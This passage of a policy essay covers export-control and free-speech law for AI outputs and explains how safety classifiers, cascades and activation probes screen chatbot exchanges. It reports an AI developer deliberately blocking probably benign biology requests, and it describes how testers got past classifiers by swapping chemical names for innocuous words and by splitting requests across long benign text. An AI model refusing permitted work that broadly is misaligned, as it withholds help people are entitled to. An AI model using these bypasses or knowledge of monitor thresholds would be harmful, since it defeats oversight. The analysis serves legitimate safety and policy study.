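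A developer would probably reply that it controls the service and not the individual answer, and might compare itself to a company that rents out computers and leaves customers responsible for what they calculate on them. But a rented computer runs the customer's own program, while the developer trained the model that supplies the missing engineering knowledge. The comparison fits better when a customer uploads a controlled drawing and asks the model to tidy up the labels.

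Just Security says that the foreign user can't be the exporter, because the user is the recipient. That may be right, but under the EAR definition of release, any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person" needs the same authorisation as an export would. A foreign user who tricks a model into revealing controlled technology may therefore have broken the rule as well. In practice, an American agency will find it much easier to penalise the developer than an anonymous user in another country.

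#### Liability without fault

Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government doesn't have to prove that the exporter intended to break the rules or was careless. Just Security points out that a jailbreak would therefore not automatically excuse the developer. Strict liability is much easier to establish than liability under the "reason to believe" test in nuclear law.

A firm that exports fifty drawings a year can manage strict liability by having a lawyer check each one. But suppose a model writes 10,000 controlled answers for foreign users in a year and a filter stops 99 per cent of them. The developer would still be responsible for 100 unauthorised exports, and it may not know about any of them. If it searches its records and finds some, the State Department "strongly encourages" it to report them, so the company that searches most thoroughly will again have the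 most to report.

Wilful ignorance is only a partial defence. Where the EAR do require knowledge, BIS's definition includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and officials can infer this awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". If a developer refused to test its model because it feared the result, officials might treat the refusal as evidence of knowledge.

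The ITAR would also require a good deal of paperwork. Under the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a single export puts a company in the business of exporting defence articles, so it must register with DDTC. If it relies on an exemption, it must record the recipient's name and address, the stated use, the date and the method of sending. For exempt technical data, it must also write a certificate and keep it for five years, even if the export was a conversation. Software could fill in most of these records, but the company would still depend on the user for the name and intended use, and would have to recognise the answer as technical data to know that it needed a record.

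### One radar answer and three recipients

Suppose a user asks a model how to get more power from an amplifier chip for a radar, and the answer explains how to raise the chip's power above a controlled level. The same text goes to a Canadian in Canada, a South African in the United States and a Russian in Russia. Just Security uses these three nationalities to illustrate how much depends on the recipient. The table applies Just Security's hedged account to the radar answer and adds what would follow if the chip were a military item under the ITAR.

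| Recipient | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR | A fact that could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Canada | May need no licence | Needs approval unless an exemption applies | The user is really in another country |
| South African in the United States | May be a deemed export that needs a licence | A deemed export that needs approval unless an exemption applies | The user has US permanent residence |
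| Russian in Russia | May be prohibited entirely | May be prohibited entirely | The information is already public |

The South African user's case is the most complicated of the three. If the user has US permanent residence, they are not a foreign person, and the developer can send them the answer as freely as to any American. Otherwise, the developer also needs to know the user's citizenship and permanent residence history. If the user later became a permanent resident of Canada, the release would count as an export to Canada under the EAR. If the user was once a Russian citizen, it would count as an export to both Russia and South Africa under the ITAR.

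Two countries' membership of the same international agreement doesn't mean that an American company can treat their citizens alike. South Africa and Russia, for example, both appear in the ITAR's list of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

To decide these cases, a developer's system would need to establish:

- whether the chip belongs on the Munitions List, on the Commerce Control List or on neither;
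- whether the answer contains the part of the technology that takes the chip past the controlled level, and whether it is correct;
- whether the same information is already public, and through which channel;
- where the user is, and every citizenship and permanent residency that matters;
- what the user intends to do with the answer, and whether the government has barred this particular person from receiving it;
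- whether a licence or an exemption already covers the transfer.

The text of the answer helps only with the first two points. The system could search published sources for the third, but failing to find a match wouldn't prove that none exists. The rest concern the user, who can lie about them. A location check based on the user's internet connection is easy to fool and doesn't establish citizenship.

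AI might help with the classification. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested language models on assigning items to export-control categories, a common task for BIS staff. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes the preliminary results as promising but calls for tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. Even a model that classified every item correctly would solve only part of the problem, because somebody who submits an item for classification describes a product that already exists, while a chatbot's user may describe part of a product and ask for the rest.

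The official procedures work only when there is time to ask. A company unsure whether its product is on the Munitions List can send DDTC a form describing the product's function, performance and history. DDTC gives a preliminary response within 10 working days, and if it has made no final decision after 45 days, the company can request faster treatment. When foreigners visit a plant to discuss technical data, the eCFR requires the company to send DDTC details of the proposed discussions for appraisal. Neither procedure works for a conversation that the user makes up as it goes along. A developer could perhaps submit sample answers and train a filter on the decisions, but DDTC's advisory opinions apply only to the matter presented and do not bind the State Department afterwards.

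Just Security concludes that developers have no satisfactory option. They can't reliably decide each case in real time. Blocking every subject on the export control lists would remove much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing from a model that students and engineers use for legitimate work. Doing nothing leaves developers exposed to penalties. This argument is convincing for the lists as a whole but less so for a small group of especially dangerous topics, where a developer could block by default and accept wrongly refusing some questions.

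### Foreign experts who test the models

Deemed-export rules can also apply inside an AI company before a model is released. Early versions may lack the safeguards of the released product, and many of the staff using them are foreign nationals. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company records how staff use its internal models, screens those with access, trains them in the rules and audits the results. Controlling access is far easier inside a company than on a public website, because an employer knows who its employees are.

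The rules cause more trouble when the work is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe how developers ask specialists to test whether a model will help with each stage of making a biological weapon. The specialists write difficult questions, hold long conversations with the model and record how easily they can get around its safeguards. Many of the best specialists come from Canada, Britain or the European Union.

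If the questions or answers used to test a model contain controlled information, sharing them with a foreign specialist may count as an export, even within the United States. The exemption for published information often won't apply, because the company keeps its test results confidential. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while companies under competitive pressure try to finish their tests within weeks. A company may therefore use only American testers or test less thoroughly. Yet once the model is released, it may give similar answers to many foreigners whom nobody has screened.

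The obstacle is more serious under the ITAR than under the EAR. Under the EAR, companies can share some biological technology without a licence with people from countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. Bloomfield and colleagues count 43 member countries, and many of the foreign experts whom American companies want to hire come from them. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents, so a company needs DDTC's approval before it shows a British specialist an answer about a militarised pathogen.

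Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A company that applies early could avoid much of the delay, at least for its regular testers. The problem therefore looks more like one of planning and legal uncertainty than an outright ban. Delay is still a problem when a company discovers a new risk shortly before release and needs a specialist whom the authorisation doesn't name.

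A separate EAR rule, which applies to Americans too, adds to the uncertainty. It bars US persons from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world. A researcher who gets a model to describe such a weapon in order to report the flaw hardly seems to be the intended target. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that good-faith testing should be legal, but they want BIS to confirm it because a mistake could lead to prison.

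In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exemption, under which approved organisations could work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries if they screened staff, kept records and accepted audits. They would keep the underlying controls, because a developer that may be liable for its model's public answers has a good reason to test those answers. The controls also hinder this testing, so an exemption for testers would make it easier while still leaving developers a reason to do it.

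### How international control lists treat AI

Other countries face similar questions, because many of them base their rules on shared lists such as Wassenaar's. These lists treat AI mainly as an export, rather than as a source of new exports. SIPRI explains that an algorithm, a set of training data or a finished model can count as software or as technology. As software, it may need a licence if it is specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a listed item. As technology, it must be "required" for the item's controlled performance, as in the EAR.

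Basic machine-learning methods usually don't meet these tests because they have so many other uses. A model trained on carefully labelled data for guiding a particular missile is much more likely to meet them. A general-purpose model is closer to the basic methods, even though it may be able to answer questions about the missile. An exporter could therefore be allowed to send the whole model abroad without a licence but still need one to send one of its answers.

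Governments can close part of this gap with catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items because of their intended use. These controls cover software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. *AI and Intellectual Property*, by the barristers' chambers 3PB, says that under UK law a company may likewise need a licence to export an AI system if the system is capable enough, or if the company knows or suspects that a weapons of mass destruction programme could use the system's output.

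Such a rule is practical when a company sells a system to a foreign laboratory and can ask what the laboratory does, but much less so for a public chatbot, whose operator may have to guess the user's purpose from the conversation alone. SIPRI reports that governments also differ in how strictly they interpret "required" and "specially designed", and recommends that they publish guidance on how the terms apply to AI. Its proposals concern algorithms, data and models, so an official who adopted all of them would still have to decide how to treat the radar answer.

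## When a restriction on content meets free-speech law

The government may have no power to forbid an answer about radar chips, even if the answer fits the export definitions exactly. The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and American courts count much technical writing as speech. How hard a restriction is to defend depends largely on whether it singles out particular content and whether it takes effect before publication.

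### Strict scrutiny and prior restraint

A law is content-based if people have to look at what somebody said to know whether it applies. Mark and Scher illustrate this with public service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in the announcements is content-based, while a ban on televising any of them after 10 p.m. is content-neutral because it treats every topic alike.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A law can fail because it restricts harmless speech, or because it ignores other speech that causes the same harm. Few laws pass, although the Supreme Court has accepted that the tailoring needn't be perfect. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a looser fit.

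A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon looks content-based, since someone has to read the explanation to apply the rule. Mark and Scher call blocking such instructions "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech", but conclude that the instructions would still be speech and that a court might well apply strict scrutiny. Anyone drafting a law would be wise to plan for strict scrutiny, because most of what a chatbot produces is text.

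A prior restraint is a ban on speech before publication. Judges presume that such bans are unconstitutional, partly because a penalty after publication lets the public see what the speaker said. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice's much-quoted test was whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article in *Progressive* met this standard, but the government has very rarely persuaded a court that a publication would do such damage.

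Requiring a licence to speak is also a prior restraint, though courts will accept it with enough safeguards. The safeguards Mark and Scher list are clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. In the 1990s, two professors who wanted to publish encryption code argued that the export rules violated the First Amendment.

### Encryption code

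Export regulations required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in May 1999. Judge Fletcher objected that the licensing scheme burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

The judges disagreed about the nature of source code, the human-readable code that programmers write and then convert into object code for a computer to run. Krause (2026) explains in a later opinion reviewing these cases, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, that the majority found Bernstein's source code expressive because cryptographers used such code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The majority took no view on object code. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building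 tool".

Bernstein's victory is not binding precedent. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the rehearing later became moot.

Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. But the judges chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes machines do things. The government had meanwhile amended its regulations, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

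In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a federal ban on distributing software that unlocks DVDs. The court accepted that programmers communicate with each other in code, but reasoned that the ban applied because of what the software could do to a disc. None of these courts held that protecting code as speech prevents the government from regulating it.

### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including an untraceable single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department first tried to stop it under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the two sides settled in 2018 without a final ruling on whether the files were speech. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and the state legislature made it a crime to give such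 files to people who aren't licensed gun manufacturers.

The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for the state. Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She noted that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that nobody has a right to do it. Anyone claiming protection must show that the code communicates ideas in the particular use the law restricts. To decide this, a court looks at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

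The Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files themselves were speech, or whether New Jersey's law was content-based or a prior restraint, because the company's complaint listed many kinds of file without explaining what they contained or how people used them. The company turned down a chance to add those details. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". According to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the state filed its opposition on November 25, and the petition is still pending.

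Krause also drew on an older contrast in which courts have treated an aeronautical chart as a tool, much like a compass, and a book about mushrooms as expression. An AI model can produce something close to either. A person who asks for the next step in a laboratory procedure may follow the answer as unthinkingly as a pilot follows a chart. But the answer is ordinary prose that the person can question, and people rely on mushroom guides too. Most explanations therefore seem closer to the book, while attack code that a software agent writes and runs without anyone reading it looks purely functional.

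If courts accept this distinction, the government may find it easier to restrict malware than written instructions for growing a pathogen, even though the pathogen could kill far more people.

### Expert advice to terrorist groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the Supreme Court decision most helpful to a government that wants to restrict technical advice. An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to use international law and resolve conflicts peacefully. The United States had designated both as terrorist organisations, and federal law made it a crime to give them "material support", including training and expert advice.

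The Court agreed that the law restricted speech because of its content, applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law anyway. It reasoned that support is fungible, so help with peaceful work frees a group's resources for violence, and that a group might use its new negotiating skills to buy time before its next attack. As Mark and Scher point out, the government didn't have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

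Mark and Scher think *Humanitarian Law Project* would help the government defend restrictions on AI models that could spread biological weapons. If the government may forbid lessons in peaceful negotiation, it has a stronger reason to forbid lessons in making a pathogen more infectious. But the law in that case applied to people who worked with, or under the direction of, organisations on a public list. They could still say whatever they liked about those groups independently. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know who is asking, and a filter blocks the answer for students as well as terrorists. The decision therefore supports a rule against knowingly advising a dangerous recipient much better than it supports removing a subject for everyone.

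### Whose speech is a model's answer?

In each of these cases, a person or organisation was trying to communicate something. It is less obvious who is speaking when a model generates an answer that nobody at the developer has read.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to computer-controlled characters in video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University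 reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

Conway declined to accept a defence early in a lawsuit and left open whether chatbots have free-speech rights, although some commentators describe the ruling as a denial of those rights. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains.

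#### The developer

A developer can argue that it speaks through its model much as a newspaper speaks through its choice of articles. In spring 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice it makes in building its model Grok is expressive and that Grok's outputs are protected speech. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a brief for *Garcia* that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of a chatbot's creators. It warned that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

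Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, reply that companies tend to disown the same outputs when they cause trouble. When Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update it described as independent of the model. OpenAI, sued over a teenager's suicide, pleaded the First Amendment in a document that also said ChatGPT came "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Lawyers often plead several defences at once, so this isn't proof of bad faith, but it makes it harder to believe that each answer expresses the company's own message.

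A developer has a fairly convincing free-speech claim when it trains a model to take a certain tone or political outlook. The claim is weak for an answer about fermenting bacteria, because the developer probably has no opinion on the subject and never chose the words.

#### The user

Mark and Scher compare a model to a tool that amplifies the speech of the person using it. The comparison fits someone who asks for help drafting a letter to a senator and then signs it. Mark and Scher acknowledge that a user has less control over a model than a painter has over a brush, but doubt that a court would deny protection for that reason.

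In high-consequence domains, the larger difficulty with treating a model's output as the user's speech is that people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer. When a student asks how a toxin blocks nerve signals, the question is the student's speech, but the model's explanation is not.

#### The public as listeners

The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, even if the sender has no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The right to receive information is the best argument for protecting a model's technical answers, because a student's interest in learning about toxins is the same whether a professor or a model wrote the explanation.

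Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. Stanger and Schneier write that she did not accept the company's free-speech argument, which is true in that the argument did not end the case. The users' right presumably depends on the chatbots' output being speech, and Garcia's lawyers argued that there is no speech without a human being who intends to communicate. They relied on an older case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the judges doubted that an animal had free-speech rights, as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts.

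Other courts may be less cautious than Conway. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts her decision with a Georgia state ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive. In a federal lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

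These lawsuits seek damages for harm that has already happened. A government ban on a topic would restrict outputs more directly, and a judge who hesitated to shield a chatbot company from a grieving parent's lawsuit might well strike down the ban. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating outputs as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers a model may give. That seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't prevent the government from justifying a narrow exception.

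### Government orders and company choices

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Anthropic did not violate anyone's constitutional rights by blocking almost all biology queries in Fable 5. A statute requiring the same block would very probably have failed strict scrutiny, because it would have covered students' homework as well as weapons research.

A company may have a constitutional right to block content. In August 2026 a federal district court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects a technology company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which sharply criticizes the distinction. Under the court's reasoning, a developer could resist a law that forced it to answer questions about pathogens.

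An official request that a company tighten its filter, often called jawboning, falls in a grey area between an order and a free choice. Officials may persuade but not threaten. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, and the police had followed up. The Supreme Court found this to be unconstitutional censorship even though no one had formally banned the books. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group.

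A government scientist who shows a developer that its model gives out a dangerous recipe, and asks the company to fix it, is almost certainly acting within free-speech law. The same request can seem like a threat if it comes from an official who can also delay a licence or cancel a contract. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order showed developers that the department can restrict access to whole models, so a developer may feel threatened by a request from its officials even if they don't mention a penalty.

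Users will find this kind of pressure hard to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that their posts were removed because of officials rather than the companies' own policies. A biologist would have the same problem if a chatbot refused to answer her question, since the developer has its own reasons to be careful. The developer may know what officials said, but it has little to gain from suing its regulator.

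At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that government attempts to control the information and viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. Such control is easier to hide when the government uses informal pressure instead of a published rule, which people can challenge in court.

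### Rules that could survive a challenge

Suppose Congress required the largest developers to block detailed production methods for a short list of pathogens and nerve agents that could each kill thousands of people. The government would have little trouble showing a compelling interest. *Humanitarian Law Project* would help it answer the objection that no particular attack was imminent.

Most of the argument would be about how narrowly the law was tailored. It would have a good chance of being upheld if it left people free to learn how the agents affect the body, read about past weapons programmes and criticise government policy. Congress would also need to explain why it restricted models but not libraries that hold some of the same facts. It could point to the help that models give with a user's specific questions, but this would be less convincing if people could get the same help from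 a freely downloadable model that the law didn't cover.

A restriction is also more likely to survive a challenge if its wording is precise. The Third Circuit rejected a claim that New Jersey's gun-file law was too vague, because the law covers particular kinds of digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun. A ban on "dangerous biological information" would give developers much less guidance and leave much more to officials' discretion.

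A rule's penalties also affect how much lawful speech it suppresses. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that shops would sell only the books their owners had inspected. Strict liability under the export rules gives developers a similar reason to block anything doubtful. A law that penalised developers for knowingly ignoring a serious flaw would be easier to defend. Judges might still treat a compulsory filter as a prior restraint, since it stops answers before anyone has read them, but a quick way to appeal a refusal would help answer that objection.

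A law requiring developers to block everything on the export control lists would probably be too broad to survive a free-speech challenge. Even a law with a short list could be vulnerable if the filter enforcing it were inaccurate. A challenger could present a vaccine researcher's refused questions in court, and the government would have to explain why a better filter could not have let them through.

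## How classifiers screen prompts and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic turns a list of rules in ordinary English, which it calls a constitution, into classifiers. The company has since redesigned the system several times, partly to cut its cost and partly because testers found ways to hide harmful answers from it.

### Writing the rules

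Sharma and colleagues published their constitution for chemical weapons. The half that defines harmful content covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled category in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers ways around the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals, such as suppliers' checks on orders. Anthropic took the list of chemicals from the convention and added the activities.

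The harmless half is much longer. It includes common medicines, soap-making, fireworks and even "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". It also includes obviously criminal requests, such as counterfeiting money and hacking into a power grid. This classifier must not flag them because it screens only for chemical weapons, and other safeguards deal with the rest.

Training a classifier on examples of harmless content helps it catch harmful content. Sharma and colleagues found that adding such examples improved the classifier's robustness by over 40 per cent. A classifier that confuses soap-making with weapons production has to be set leniently to avoid blocking questions about soap, and a lenient setting lets more weapons questions through.

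### From rules to a classifier

Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers instead of waiting for real attackers to supply them. A language model without safety training writes questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply a pool of ordinary questions. The developers remove refusals that the model wrote by accident, since these can make the classifier worse.

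They then train an existing language model on the labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a model with no prior safety training. A model already trained to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has more trouble learning a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

A classifier can also read a written policy each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in October 2025, reasons directly from such a policy, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. This would suit a government that kept revising its definitions. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and the reasoning takes time and computing power.

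### Choosing the threshold

A trained classifier acts when its score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. One limit was that the system could flag at most 5 per cent of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

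The 5 per cent limit was a human choice about how many innocent people to inconvenience, and could not have been derived from the training data. Two companies could adopt the same constitution but block very different amounts of chemistry content by setting different thresholds. A law that prescribed the rules but not the threshold would let companies determine much of its effect.

A developer may also block harmless content on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifier acts on requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

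### Separate classifiers for the question and the answer

In Anthropic's January 2025 design, an input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary for general readers, gives an example of the rules, which allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Models write their answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it can stop the answer mid-sentence. This lets users read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end. But the system can't take back words the user has already read, so it has to stop harmful answers quickly. In one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

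Sharma and colleagues estimated that the two classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Much of the text they screen is input, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in a sample of real conversations, compared with about 600 for answers. Inputs are presumably so long because they include earlier messages and attached documents.

This design was weak because the output classifier checked the answer without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words such as "food flavorings", so the answer looked like a recipe to anyone who hadn't read the instructions. Other attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it in fragments through a long, benign text.

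### Reading the answer with the question

Anthropic's next design used one classifier for the whole exchange. It scores the question first, then checks the answer together with the question, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. If the question sets up a code, the classifier can use the question to interpret the answer. Cunningham and colleagues didn't have to train a classifier specially for this, because their existing input classifier also worked on whole exchanges.

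With the new design, testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with separate classifiers. The comparison is a little rough because it uses 15 weaknesses in all and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The new design also cost about 50 per cent more because a larger classifier had to read every answer.

### Screening in two stages

Most people who use a chatbot don't ask about anything like chemical weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every exchange is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore added a classifier that uses less compute. It screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. They call this arrangement a cascade.

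The smaller classifier can be allowed many false alarms because its flags don't block anything. It might well flag the cook's question about mustard, but the larger classifier would then read the exchange and clear it without the cook noticing. The larger classifier reads only the exchanges that the smaller one flags, so the developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

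If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute to check an exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and the larger one checks about a tenth of them, which adds an average of 0.1 units per exchange. The total is 0.43 units per exchange instead of 1, and the smaller classifier accounts for 77 per cent of it. Cunningham and colleagues reported a larger reduction, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but a newer and more efficient large classifier contributed a threefold reduction by itself.

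### Linear probes

With most of the cost now in the first screen, the obvious next step was to make that screen almost free. A model already does a great deal of calculation on each token. Every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. The model normally discards them after use. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

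p<sub>t</sub> = σ(W · ψ<sub>t</sub> + b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the position of the latest token in the exchange.
- ψ<sub>t</sub> (psi) is the list of activations at that position, from one layer or from several layers joined together.
- W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training.
- The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
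- b is a constant, also learned, that shifts the total up or down.
- σ (sigma) is the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which converts any total z into a number between 0 and 1.
- p<sub>t</sub> is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to token t.

The total before the conversion, z, is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, and higher logits correspond to higher probabilities.

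Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of openly available models from Google, to illustrate how much computation screening takes. A probe that uses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Why the probe averages its scores

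A probe that scores each token separately gives erratic scores. When the answer to the cook reaches the word "mustard", a few activations might resemble those for the chemical weapon and produce one very high score. If a single high score could stop the answer, the cook would not get the full recipe.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average logit over a sliding window of M tokens, with M set to 16:

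z̄<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / M

Suppose the logit is 6 at "mustard" and −4 at the other 15 tokens. A logit of 6 alone corresponds to a probability above 99 per cent, but the average logit is about −3.4, or a probability of 3 per cent, so the system lets the answer continue. An answer that explained how to make a weapon would probably score high for many tokens in a row, which would keep its average high. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

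Training has a related difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers might begin with the same history of the First World War before one describes gas masks and the other explains how to make the gas. Ordinary training would label the same opening harmless in one case and harmful in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a 50 per cent score. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Training then penalises the probe only slightly for scoring the shared opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

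#### Combining a probe with a classifier

The probe did almost as well on a collection of recorded attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to the Haiku classifier. For these, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives the mustard recipe a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final logit is −0.25, and the recipe would get through if the threshold were 0.

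Cunningham and colleagues compare the cost of the four designs, taking the separate classifiers as 100:

| Design | How it screens an exchange | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Scores the question and the answer apart | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Scores the answer together with the question | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 |
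| Probe and classifier | Probe first, then both scores combined | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In early 2025, a company could reasonably have objected that a legal duty to screen every exchange would raise its costs by almost a quarter. That objection is much weaker now, at least for companies that can build a similar system.

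Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else sees the activations. A firm that builds a product on another company's model can screen the text with its own classifier, but it has to rely on the model's operator to run a probe.

### How other developers screen for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar design for cybersecurity. A probe passes traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system uses that model and the probe's score to determine what to block. Anthropic trained the system mostly on tasks in which the model acts as an agent and uses software tools over many steps, because these tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

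OpenAI has also used two tiers for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first, a fast classifier that determines whether content "is related to biology". They contrast this with their own first screen, which looks for jailbreak attempts. Based on the system card's description, Fable 5.1's cyber probe seems closer to OpenAI's topic filter. Sorting by topic is easier than judging harm, and doing it first makes little difference to users as long as the next stage is accurate.

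To help prevent cyberattacks, OpenAI also monitors the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that monitors would read this reasoning whenever its Astra model worked as an agent, including during training and testing, and would trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, after the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack.

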